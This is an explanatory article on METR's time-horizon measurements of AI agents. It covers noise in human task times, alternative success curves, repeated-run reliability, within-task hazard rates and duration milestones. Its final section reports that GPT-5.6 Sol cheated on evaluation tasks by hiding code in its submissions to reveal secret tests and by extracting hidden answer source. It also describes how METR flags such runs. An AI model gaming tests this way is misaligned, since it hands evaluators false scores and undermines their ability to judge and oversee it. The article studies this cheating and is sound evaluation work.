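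Errors in the recorded times push T50 and T80 in opposite directions. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A strong agent that passes a task recorded as 20 hours may have done only 10 hours' worth of work, so its T50 comes out too high. T80 comes out too low because some long tasks have recorded times that are too short, and an agent's failures on these seemingly easy tasks have a large effect on the curve.

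In METR's note, Barry tried two corrections. He first shortened every task of more than eight hours to eight, which reduced recent models' T50 by 10 to 15 percent and had less effect on T80. He then used SIMEX, a technique that adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, refits the curve each time, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX cut T50 by 36 percent, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised T80 by 9 percent. For models before Opus 4.5, T50 hardly changed, but T80 still rose.

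These corrections are very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's T50 ranged from no change to a 150 percent increase. Overall, he guesses that T80 should be about 20 percent longer, but he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase.

SIMEX also assumes that the recorded times scatter around the true ones, but the true times might instead scatter around the recorded ones, for example if experts gave the same round number to several different tasks. Zhao, who applied SIMEX to another quantity, showed that it overcorrects in that case, and that we can't tell which kind of error the data contain from the effect of adding noise.

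### METR's correction of March 3, 2026

METR's own fitting mistake, the penalty on steep slopes, had flattened the curves as well. Instead of choosing the T50 and slope that made the observed results most probable, the program had, according to METR, maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − (slope)²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits, and the second term is the penalty. On March 3, METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

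The mistaken penalty flattened the fitted curves, which made T50 too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its T50 lies near the long end, where a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 percent. A weak model's T50 lies near the short end, where a flatter curve falls to 50 percent sooner. The penalty also generally shortened T80 for all models. Correcting it changed T80 more for earlier models than for recent ones.

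### Other curves for the same results

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to the corrected curve. They included the Weibull curve, the version with one shared slope, the version with a 99.5 percent cap on success, and a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which allows for many more failures on easy tasks. Other versions minimized squared errors, which gives less weight to surprising results. Four assumed no formula. One of these took a simple average of the success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

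For recent models, the reasonable alternative curves reduced T50 by up to 35 percent and increased T80 by up to 100 percent, mostly narrowing the gap between them. The table shows four of the curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to the choice of curve because its T50 was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR published the noise-adjusted horizons with their percentage changes, so the unadjusted horizons can be calculated from them.

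| Curve | T50 | T80 | T50/T80 | T50/T80 after noise adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 6.0 |
| Log-logistic, 99.5 percent cap | 11.2 hours | 1 h 17 min | 9 | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 h 8 min | 10 | 5.5 |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Adjusting for noisy human times brings the four ratios much closer together. Errors in task lengths may therefore explain much of the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's horizons.

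One of the methods without a formula helps to settle the dispute between Moss and METR. It estimates the success rate at each length from results on tasks of similar length, whatever their difficulty, so it comes close to estimating the marginal curve directly. It puts Opus 4.6's T80 at about 68 minutes, compared with 70 minutes from METR's curve. If METR's figure were ten times too long for a random task, the two estimates should be far apart. This check covers only one model, and the method smooths over a wide range of lengths, but the result supports Kwa and Barry.

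None of these choices moved the horizons outside METR's wide confidence intervals, which mainly reflect how much the results depend on which tasks are in the suite. For example, when Barry left out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's T50 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0 to 50 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

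### Nguyen and Fithian's curves

The log-logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026, when they reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They define a time horizon using the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, which makes it marginal in Moss's sense.

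They fitted two models. The first replaces the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that never turns downward. All 26 systems share the same spline and slope. The second model adds a spread in difficulty around the spline. It also accounts for similarities between related tasks and for the tendency of repeated attempts at one task to end the same way. They averaged over the spread to get the success curve, as Moss did.

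In METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa had recommended measuring T80 with a spline, but thought the suite had too few tasks for it. Barry tried fitting a separate spline for each AI system, but this did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think theirs did better because they used the results of all 26 systems to fit a single spline.

The spline is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon is so uncertain. An AI system can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Moss had seen little curvature in the same data, and *BRIDGE* (2026), which applied item-response theory to several benchmarks, also found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Both findings are compatible with a short flat stretch in an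 otherwise nearly straight line.

To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. One of their scores tests T80 directly. It gives a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the predicted horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer task. The expected penalty is lowest when the predicted horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 80 percent. For the 50 percent horizon, the two penalties are equal.

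Both models outperformed the shared-slope log-logistic curve at both thresholds under all three of the researchers' task weightings. Most of the improvement came from systems with a T50 between 2 and 15 minutes, whose horizons lie in the flat stretch. Some of their T50s moved outside METR's original 95 percent confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The three curves are almost the same for the strongest systems, so the new models barely change the most recent 80 percent horizons.

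The flat stretch also complicates comparisons between models. An agent with a T50 slightly above 30 minutes might reach 80 percent success only on tasks of a few minutes. A stronger agent whose 50 and 80 percent horizons are both above 30 minutes would have a smaller gap between them, even if its success depended on difficulty in the same way.

### Does the ratio differ between models?

Zhao fitted a separate slope for each of the ten strongest models on METR's revised suite. His T50s differ from METR's because he used a different fitting procedure. For a log-logistic curve, the ratio of T50 to T80 is 4^(1/β), so his slopes imply the following ratios.

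| Model | T50 | T50/T80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1.7 hours | 4.9 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1.7 hours | 4.3 |
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 8.0 |

The three models with the longest T50 also have the three highest ratios. At face value, this would mean the newest agents have improved more on long tasks than in reliability on shorter ones.

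There are good reasons to doubt this. A single model's ratio can change a lot with the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 3.5 on METR's first suite and 5.7 on the revised one, a bigger difference than that between most models in the table. The models with the highest ratios are also the ones whose T50 lies among the longest tasks, where most human times are estimates. For Opus 4.6, the adjustment for noisy times removed most of the excess.

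A few odd failures on very short tasks can also raise the ratio. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, xAI's Grok 4, which previously had the largest ratio, had failed tasks as short as two seconds and two minutes.

The held-out comparisons also support using a single ratio for all models. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, in line with METR's earlier result. Barry also tried giving each model its own slope but pulling it toward the average. According to METR, predictions improved as the pull got stronger, so he used one slope for all models. The true slopes could still differ somewhat, but with about 230 tasks, the error in estimating each one outweighs any real differences.

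If all models share a slope, each model's T80 is about 1/5.2 of its T50, so the 80 percent horizon adds no information about how models compare. Sharing the slope would raise Opus 4.6's T80 from 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 36 minutes without any change in how often it passed a task.

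## October and November 2026: what repeated runs of the same task reveal

An agent that passes half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always pass the same half. Both cases look the same on a success curve, but running each task several times can distinguish them.

METR now launches six runs of every task. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon and always failed another third. That puts it between an agent with an even chance on every task, which would get six matching results on only 3 percent of them, and an agent whose result on a given task never changes, which would get six matching results on all of them.

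Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same pattern in all the results they reanalyzed. In 83 percent of system-task pairs, every run ended the same way. They would have expected about 60 percent if the fitted curve gave the right success rate for every task and the runs were independent. Even 60 percent is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

Runs of the same task share every feature of it that isn't captured by how long it takes a human, such as whether the system knows the software involved. Six runs of one task therefore provide less information than single runs of six different tasks. The results don't suggest that one run influences the next.

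### When every run has to succeed

*Repeated-run success*, written pass^r, is the probability that r separate runs of the same task all succeed. To see how it differs from an ordinary success rate, take an agent like GPT-5 and suppose that its success rate is 1 on a third of the tasks, 0 on another third and 0.5 on the rest. It succeeds half the time overall. The chance that four runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed is

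pass^4 = (1 + 0 + 0.5^4) / 3 = 0.35

The table compares this agent with one that has an even chance on every task.

| Outcome | Thirds | Even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Two runs both succeed | 42 percent | 25 percent |
| Four runs all succeed | 35 percent | 6 percent |
| At least one of four runs succeeds | 65 percent | 94 percent |

The first agent is much more consistent, but it gains much less from extra attempts. Its pass^r never falls below a third, however many successes in a row a user requires. After four successes or four failures in a row on a task, it has a 97 percent chance of getting the same result on the fifth run.

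The example slightly oversimplifies, because six successes out of six don't prove that an agent never fails. An agent with a 90 percent success rate gets six in a row about half the time. Some tasks in the "always" group are therefore probably just easy, and the agent would still occasionally fail them.

Agreement between runs also doesn't make agents reliable. According to a Princeton tracker of agent reliability, agents often fail to consistently solve tasks they are able to solve. Every model shows a substantial gap between the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time. In the thirds example, that gap is 30 percentage points over four runs. It would be zero if the agent always passed or always failed each task, and 88 points if it had an even chance on every task. The tracker also shows that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run,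 but in a different order.

Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría measured repeated-run success on METR's data in *The Reliability Gap*, a preprint posted on Research Square in October 2026. According to Zhao's summary, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary T50 on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on the revised one. For an agent with a T50 of one hour, that is about 25 minutes.

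The shrinkage is modest because agents usually pass a task again if they have passed it once. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84 percent success rate on a single run to have an even chance of succeeding in all four runs. With METR's typical slope of 0.87, the log-logistic curve reaches 84 percent at about nine minutes, but agents do better than that.

The 80 percent horizon (T80) is therefore relevant to someone who gives an agent a series of new tasks and accepts one failure in five. Repeated-run success matters more to someone who gives the agent the same job every week and can find out in a few trials whether the agent can do it.

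### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a declining hazard

Hamilton and Ord concluded in early 2026 that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Repeated runs can also help test this against the alternative in a footnote to Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that the results come from a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *The Impact of Heterogeneity in Individual Frailty on the Dynamics of Mortality* (James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard, 1979) describes a population in which some people are frailer than others. The frail tend to die first, so those still alive at 90 are unusually robust. As a result, the population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any individual's risk of dying does.

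For a version with AI agents, suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of two hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Each group has its own constant hazard rate, 0.6 percent per minute for the easy tasks and 4.6 percent per minute for the hard ones. The last column gives the hazard rate an analyst would calculate from the success curve for all tasks combined.

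| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 15 minutes | 92 percent | 50 percent | 71 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 30 minutes | 84 percent | 25 percent | 55 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 1 hour | 71 percent | 6 percent | 38 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 2 hours | 50 percent | 0.4 percent | 25 percent | 0.6 percent |

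The apparent hazard falls by more than three quarters, even though the agent's hazard rate never falls during a task. At two hours, nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, so the apparent hazard is close to the rate for easy tasks alone.

METR's data has a separate set of tasks at each length, so tasks don't drop out of it the way people drop out of a population. The arithmetic is still the same, as long as every length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

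The effect is large enough to produce the curves that persuaded Ord. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but differed widely in difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The curve had a κ of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton reported for leading models.

### Which hazards can produce the same curve

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, worked out how much one can infer about hazards within tasks from a success curve. He discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and says he checked the proofs and results himself. The central formula takes only a few lines to verify, but the estimates from METR's data depend on a much longer program, which he has published.

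His model gives every task a frailty, Z, which multiplies its hazard rate throughout. A task with a frailty of 2 is twice as risky at every point as a task with a frailty of 1. An agent completes a task with human time t with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k is the within-task shape. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The frailties can have any distribution, but the model assumes it is the same for short and long tasks. Averaging over the frailties gives the success curve.

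Mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten a success curve but never steepen it, so the curve sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any k of at least κ. A gentle slope may mean that the hazard falls within each task, or that a wide spread in difficulty has flattened a steeper curve for each task.

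For the log-logistic curve, the ratio of the two published horizons shows which cases remain possible.

| Slope of the curve | T50/T80 | Possible hazards within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | more than 4 | falling, constant or rising |
| β = 1 | 4 | constant or rising |
| β above 1 | less than 4 | rising |

METR's typical slope of 0.87 is consistent with a hazard that rises, stays constant or falls during a task. So is Opus 4.5's elevenfold gap, which had looked like a sign of a falling hazard. Fitting a log-logistic or Weibull curve to more tasks would make the curve more precise, but no such curve can rule out a rising hazard within a task.

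### How two runs tell the hazards apart

In the example with easy and hard tasks, running each 30-minute task twice gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks. Both runs succeed 71 percent of the time if the task is easy (0.84 × 0.84) and 6 percent of the time if it is hard, or 38 percent on average. The agent's success rate on a single run of a one-hour task is the same, because with a constant hazard rate, two half-hour runs carry the same total risk as one hour-long run, whether the task is easy or hard.

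Pass^2 at 30 minutes no longer matches the single-run success rate at one hour if the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard rises, the second half hour is riskier than the first, so two half-hour runs carry less risk than one hour-long run, and pass^2 is higher than the one-hour success rate. If the hazard falls, pass^2 is lower.

In Zhao's model, the comparison gives a value for k. The total risk in a task grows in proportion to t^k, so a single run has twice the risk when the task is 2^(1/k) times as long. Hence

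pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

and for r runs, r takes the place of 2. The next table applies the formula to tasks at an agent's T50, for a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. The single-run success curve is identical in all three rows.

| Within-task shape | Hazard during a task | Longer task with the same risk as two runs | Two runs both succeed at T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | falls | 2.4 times as long | 33.3 percent |
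| k = 1 | constant | 2 times as long | 36.5 percent |
| k = 2 | rises | 1.4 times as long | 43.1 percent |

Agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Runs agree when tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and a wide spread in difficulty flattens the overall curve. If the overall curve still has a slope of 0.8 despite this, the curve for each single task must be considerably steeper, and a steep enough curve requires a rising hazard.

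The differences between the rows are small, so estimating k requires many tasks. In the thirds example, two runs both succeed 41.7 percent of the time. With the slope Zhao fitted to GPT-5 on the revised suite, this implies a k of 1.6, while 43.9 percent would imply a k of 2.2.

The same formula applies to Merlet Echavarría's four-run horizons. Under a constant hazard, they would be a quarter of T50, but the measured horizons are shorter than T50 by factors of only 2.33 and 2.39, which correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría interpreted these results only as a gap in reliability, and Zhao linked them to hazard rates.

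### What METR's runs show

METR has published the outcome of every run behind both versions of its measurements. Zhao used 41,629 runs on the original suite and 24,008 on the revised one. The two sets share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Zhao estimated k for each model that had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once, and looked most closely at frontier models, defined as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes.

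Runs that METR launched together may have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a shared technical fault, which would make k look too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, counting runs as separate batches if they started more than an hour apart. The table gives these estimates and their 95 percent intervals, converted from the 1/k values he reports.

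| Model | Suite | k | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| o3 | original | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | original | 3.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 2.3 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | original | 4.1 | 1.6 to 33 |
| Claude 4 Opus | revised | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| o3 | revised | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | revised | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
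| GPT-5.3-Codex | revised | 1.9 | 1.04 to 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | revised | 1.8 | 0.95 to 3.6 |

On the original suite, the intervals for all five frontier models were above 1, which suggests a rising hazard. On the revised suite, only five of the ten frontier models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals above 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models had intervals above 1.

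Zhao found no sign of the declining hazard that Hamilton and Ord had inferred. In his main analyses, no interval for any model on either suite lies entirely below 1. He points out that a decline could still exist undetected, and for many weaker models the intervals include falling, constant and rising hazards.

The ordinary success curves for o3 and GPT-5 also hint at a rising hazard. On the original suite, Zhao's fitted slopes are 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, and a slope above 1 is possible only if the hazard rises. But he gives no margin of error for the slopes, and both are below 1 on the revised suite.

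The result on the revised suite depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten frontier models had an interval above 1. When he used only the tasks with estimated times, he could analyze six frontier models, and none of them did either. On the original suite, three of the five still had intervals above 1 when he used only the timed tasks.

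Smaller samples widen the intervals, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates also moved. Across all models with enough data on the revised suite, the median k was about 1.5 for all tasks, 1.3 for timed tasks and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. The combined figure is higher than either part, so combining two kinds of task that differ in more than length could produce some of the apparent rise, although the three medians don't cover exactly the same models. Zhao names errors in the human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible causes but has not established either.

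Random errors in the human times probably didn't push k above 1. If the recorded times scatter around the true ones, the estimate of k is too low. Adjusting for such errors with SIMEX, the technique METR had tried on its horizons, raised the median k of the frontier models from 1.9 to 2.3 on the revised suite and from 2.6 to 2.9 on the original. If instead the true times scatter around the recorded ones, the errors leave k unchanged.

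### What the estimates assume

The result would change if separate runs agree for some reason other than the difficulty of the task. Using different batches removes only the causes that runs within a batch share. Pooled over all models, runs from the same batch agreed no more often than runs from different batches. This is weak reassurance, because in simulations the test detected a true correlation of 0.1 at most 13 percent of the time. But the correlation would have to be at least 0.26 on the revised suite, and at least 0.57 on the original, to bring a frontier model's k down to 1 by itself.

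The model also requires the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. METR's suites don't obviously meet this condition, since the shortest tasks are single steps and the longest are research problems. Leaving out the single-step tasks did not change the number of frontier models with intervals above 1 on either suite. Nguyen and Fithian's second model allows the spread in difficulty to vary with human time, but they used it to estimate horizons and did not study hazards within tasks.

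The formula linking pass^2 to k could also fail if METR reran the harder long tasks more often than the others. In Zhao's two numerical examples, this bias made a constant hazard look like a falling one, but he could not determine its direction in general.

One way to check the model is to estimate k from three runs and compare the result with the estimate from two, since the estimates should match if the model is right. They differed significantly for 5 of 20 agents on the revised suite and 3 of 31 on the original, more than expected from chance alone. The model therefore fits most agents tolerably, but not all.

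The conclusion about direction doesn't depend on the Weibull form. If the average hazard never increases as a task gets longer, doubling a task's length can at most double its risk, so pass^2 can't exceed the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long. But pass^2 did exceed that rate for the models with intervals above 1. This test still assumed that the overall success curve is log-logistic. When Zhao dropped that assumption as well, the intervals became too wide to be informative.

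Zhao's largest assumption is that an eight-hour task behaves like a shorter task that continues for longer, which has to be true for a hazard rate *within* a task to make sense. This can't be tested with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. The risk of failure can also change during a task. Someone starting METR's eight-hour backtesting task, for example, will spend the first few minutes reading code, with hardly any chance to fail. METR also chooses long tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, which makes the assumption harder to defend than it would be for a long list of sums.

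### Two readings of a k above 1

If a long task behaves like a short one continued, a k above 1 means that the agent's risk of failure rises as it works, because its context fills up or its earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Most experiments that count errors step by step found such a rise on artificial tasks.

Longer agent runs also provide some evidence that the risk of failure rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last. But the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Many of the later steps therefore came after the first error, while a hazard rate measures only the risk of making that first error.

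Without that supposition, k describes differences between tasks. A value above 1 means a task that takes humans twice as long carries more than twice the risk of failure, perhaps because it poses a harder problem from the start. An agent could have the same risk in every minute of an eight-hour task and a far lower risk in every minute of a ten-minute task. Zhao considers METR's data compatible with both readings.

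The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. If risk rises as an agent works, a developer can help by splitting the work into stages and starting each with a clean record. Splitting won't help much if the long task is hard because it requires an idea that the agent never finds.

Pranay Mahendrakar had argued a month earlier that the competing accounts of failure are compatible. His preprint *Three Hazards under One Horizon*, posted on Zenodo in October 2026, distinguishes the constant-hazard model, models in which each step becomes less reliable, and METR's log-logistic curve. As Zhao summarizes it, these describe different levels of the same data. An agent could become more error-prone with each step but repair enough of its mistakes to keep the hazard constant within each task, while the variety of tasks produces a log-logistic curve across the suite.

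According to the preprint's subtitle, which account is right barely affects the trend in 50 percent horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of success rates across tasks. For GPT-5, this distribution would show the three groups of tasks that a 50 percent success rate hides.

The T99 for a new task drawn at random depends only on the success curve, and many values of k can produce the same curve, so knowing k would not by itself improve the estimate. Knowing k would help with advice about a particular job, such as whether an agent that has finished three quarters of it is likely to finish the rest. How much retries can help also depends on k, and on the cost of checking their results.

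### An experiment that could decide

Zhao proposes nested tasks, which are progressively longer portions of one piece of work, and these could show which of the two readings is correct. A four-hour programming project, for example, might have one version that covers the first hour of human work and another that covers the first two hours, each with its own scoring program. An agent would attempt every version many times, starting from scratch each time.

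If an agent completes the one-hour version of a task 80 percent of the time, the three kinds of hazard predict quite different success rates for the longer versions.

| Version | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 2 hours | 71 percent | 64 percent | 41 percent |
| 4 hours | 60 percent | 41 percent | 3 percent |

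Each column covers a single project, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot make the hazard appear to fall. If nested tasks gave a k near 1 while METR's separate tasks still gave 2, longer tasks would be harder from the start. If nested tasks also gave 2, the risk of failure itself would rise during a task.

That would not show whether the agent gets worse or the later work is harder. A researcher could give the agent a correct version of the first three hours' work and have it do only the fourth hour's. If it does this about as well as the first hour's, the problem came from what it carried over from its own earlier work. Inserting errors, as Zhao also suggests, would show how often the agent repairs them and whether they lead to more.

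One project would need a great many runs because it uses the success rate on the one-hour version of a task to predict the rate on the four-hour version. If the agent succeeds in 80 percent of 50 one-hour runs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points in each direction, and the constant-hazard prediction for four hours ranges from 23 to 69 percent. With 1,000 runs, the prediction still ranges from 36 to 46 percent.

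If the hazard is constant, the chance that four runs of a project's one-hour version all succeed equals the chance that one run of its four-hour version succeeds. This holds for every project, whatever its difficulty, so it also holds for the average across projects. Researchers could therefore run each version a handful of times on a few hundred projects and compare the average chance of four one-hour successes with the average four-hour success rate, without estimating any single project's success rate precisely.

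Timing people would cost less than in METR's studies, because someone who completes the whole project also completes every shorter version along the way, so one attempt gives a time for each. Designing the versions is harder, because an agent that knows it will be scored after an hour may take a shortcut that would ruin the remaining three hours of work. Every version would therefore have to require work that the rest of the project can build on.

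## 2023 to 2026: how the success rate moves the date of a duration milestone

Forecasters often describe future AI with *duration milestones*, which are definitions or forecasts based on the length of the tasks it can do, such as eight hours or a month. An agent reaches any given length at 50 percent success well before it reaches it at 80 or 99 percent, so a milestone that doesn't specify a success rate has no single date.

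### Which milestones state a success rate

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed an early duration milestone in May 2023 in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Ngo calls a system a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. For a one-hour AGI, that time is one hour.

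Ngo's definition doesn't specify a success rate. Its two uses of "most" refer to the share of tasks and the share of experts, and it measures the agent against experts, who also fail. Hamilton's curve for the people METR timed puts their success rate at about 28 percent on eight-hour tasks, so an agent could outperform them at that length while failing more than half the time. METR's payment scheme probably lowered the human rate, but even with a higher human rate, the definition wouldn't specify the rate an agent needs.

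In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. They expected it to reach one month, which they counted as 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, predicts when AI companies will have an *automated coder*, an AI that could take over all their programming. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss sets the required horizon at 125 years of human work and calculates arrival dates at both 50 and 80 percent success. *AI 2027* used 80 percent horizons. According to Ramez Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario had AI completing tasks several months long by that month and more than a year long by the end of 2027.

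The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, also uses an 80 percent success rate, in a question about eight-hour tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports 80 percent horizons for cybersecurity tasks.

| Milestone or measure | Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's t-AGI | any time t | none, compares AI with experts |
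| Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation | 1 month (167 hours) | 50 percent |
| Automated coder, in Moss's calculation | 125 years | 50 and 80 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute's question | 8 hours | 80 percent |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber horizons | no fixed length | 80 percent |

The milestones also cover different work. Ngo's definition includes every kind of cognitive task, whereas METR's extrapolation applies to software tasks like those in its suite.

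The date of a one-month milestone also depends on how "a month" is defined. A calendar month has about 730 hours, 4.4 times as many as METR's 167-hour working month. If horizons double every four months, they take another eight or nine months to grow from 167 hours to 730.

### The longest horizons METR measured in the first half of 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It put the model's 50 percent horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50 percent horizon is about 5 times the 80 percent horizon, as METR's shared-slope curve would predict. Naam reads the 80 percent horizon as 4 hours.

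With the new result, METR posted a warning that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An agent with a 16-hour T50 fails few of the suite's tasks, so its T50 estimate depends on a small number of very long tasks, most of which no one has timed.

The upper end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval for T50 is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the date at which T50 reaches a given length is uncertain by about 11 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to almost 15 months.

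METR's chart is also an incomplete record of the best models. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes the result only once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. A model may therefore pass a milestone some time before its horizon appears on the chart.

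By September, METR was also using other tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. One task was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another was a set of conceptual arguments.

METR then updated its measurements on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations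 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons. Success rates are harder to measure on open-ended tasks, because someone must first decide how good an evaluation or an argument has to be to count as a pass.

Errors in human task times affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would make a milestone's date almost five months earlier or later. Accounting for failed human attempts raised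 horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which makes the date about one and a half to two months earlier.

### When an agent cheats

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. METR looks for runs in which an agent passed without doing the task as intended. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score.

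This decision determined the result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

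Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each take people 16 hours. It passes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. There are three ways to score these runs.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 percent |
| Leave them out | 57 percent |
| Count them as successes | 70 percent |

The agent's 50 percent horizon is below 16 hours in the first case and above 16 hours in the other two. Counting the runs as failures probably understates the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do.

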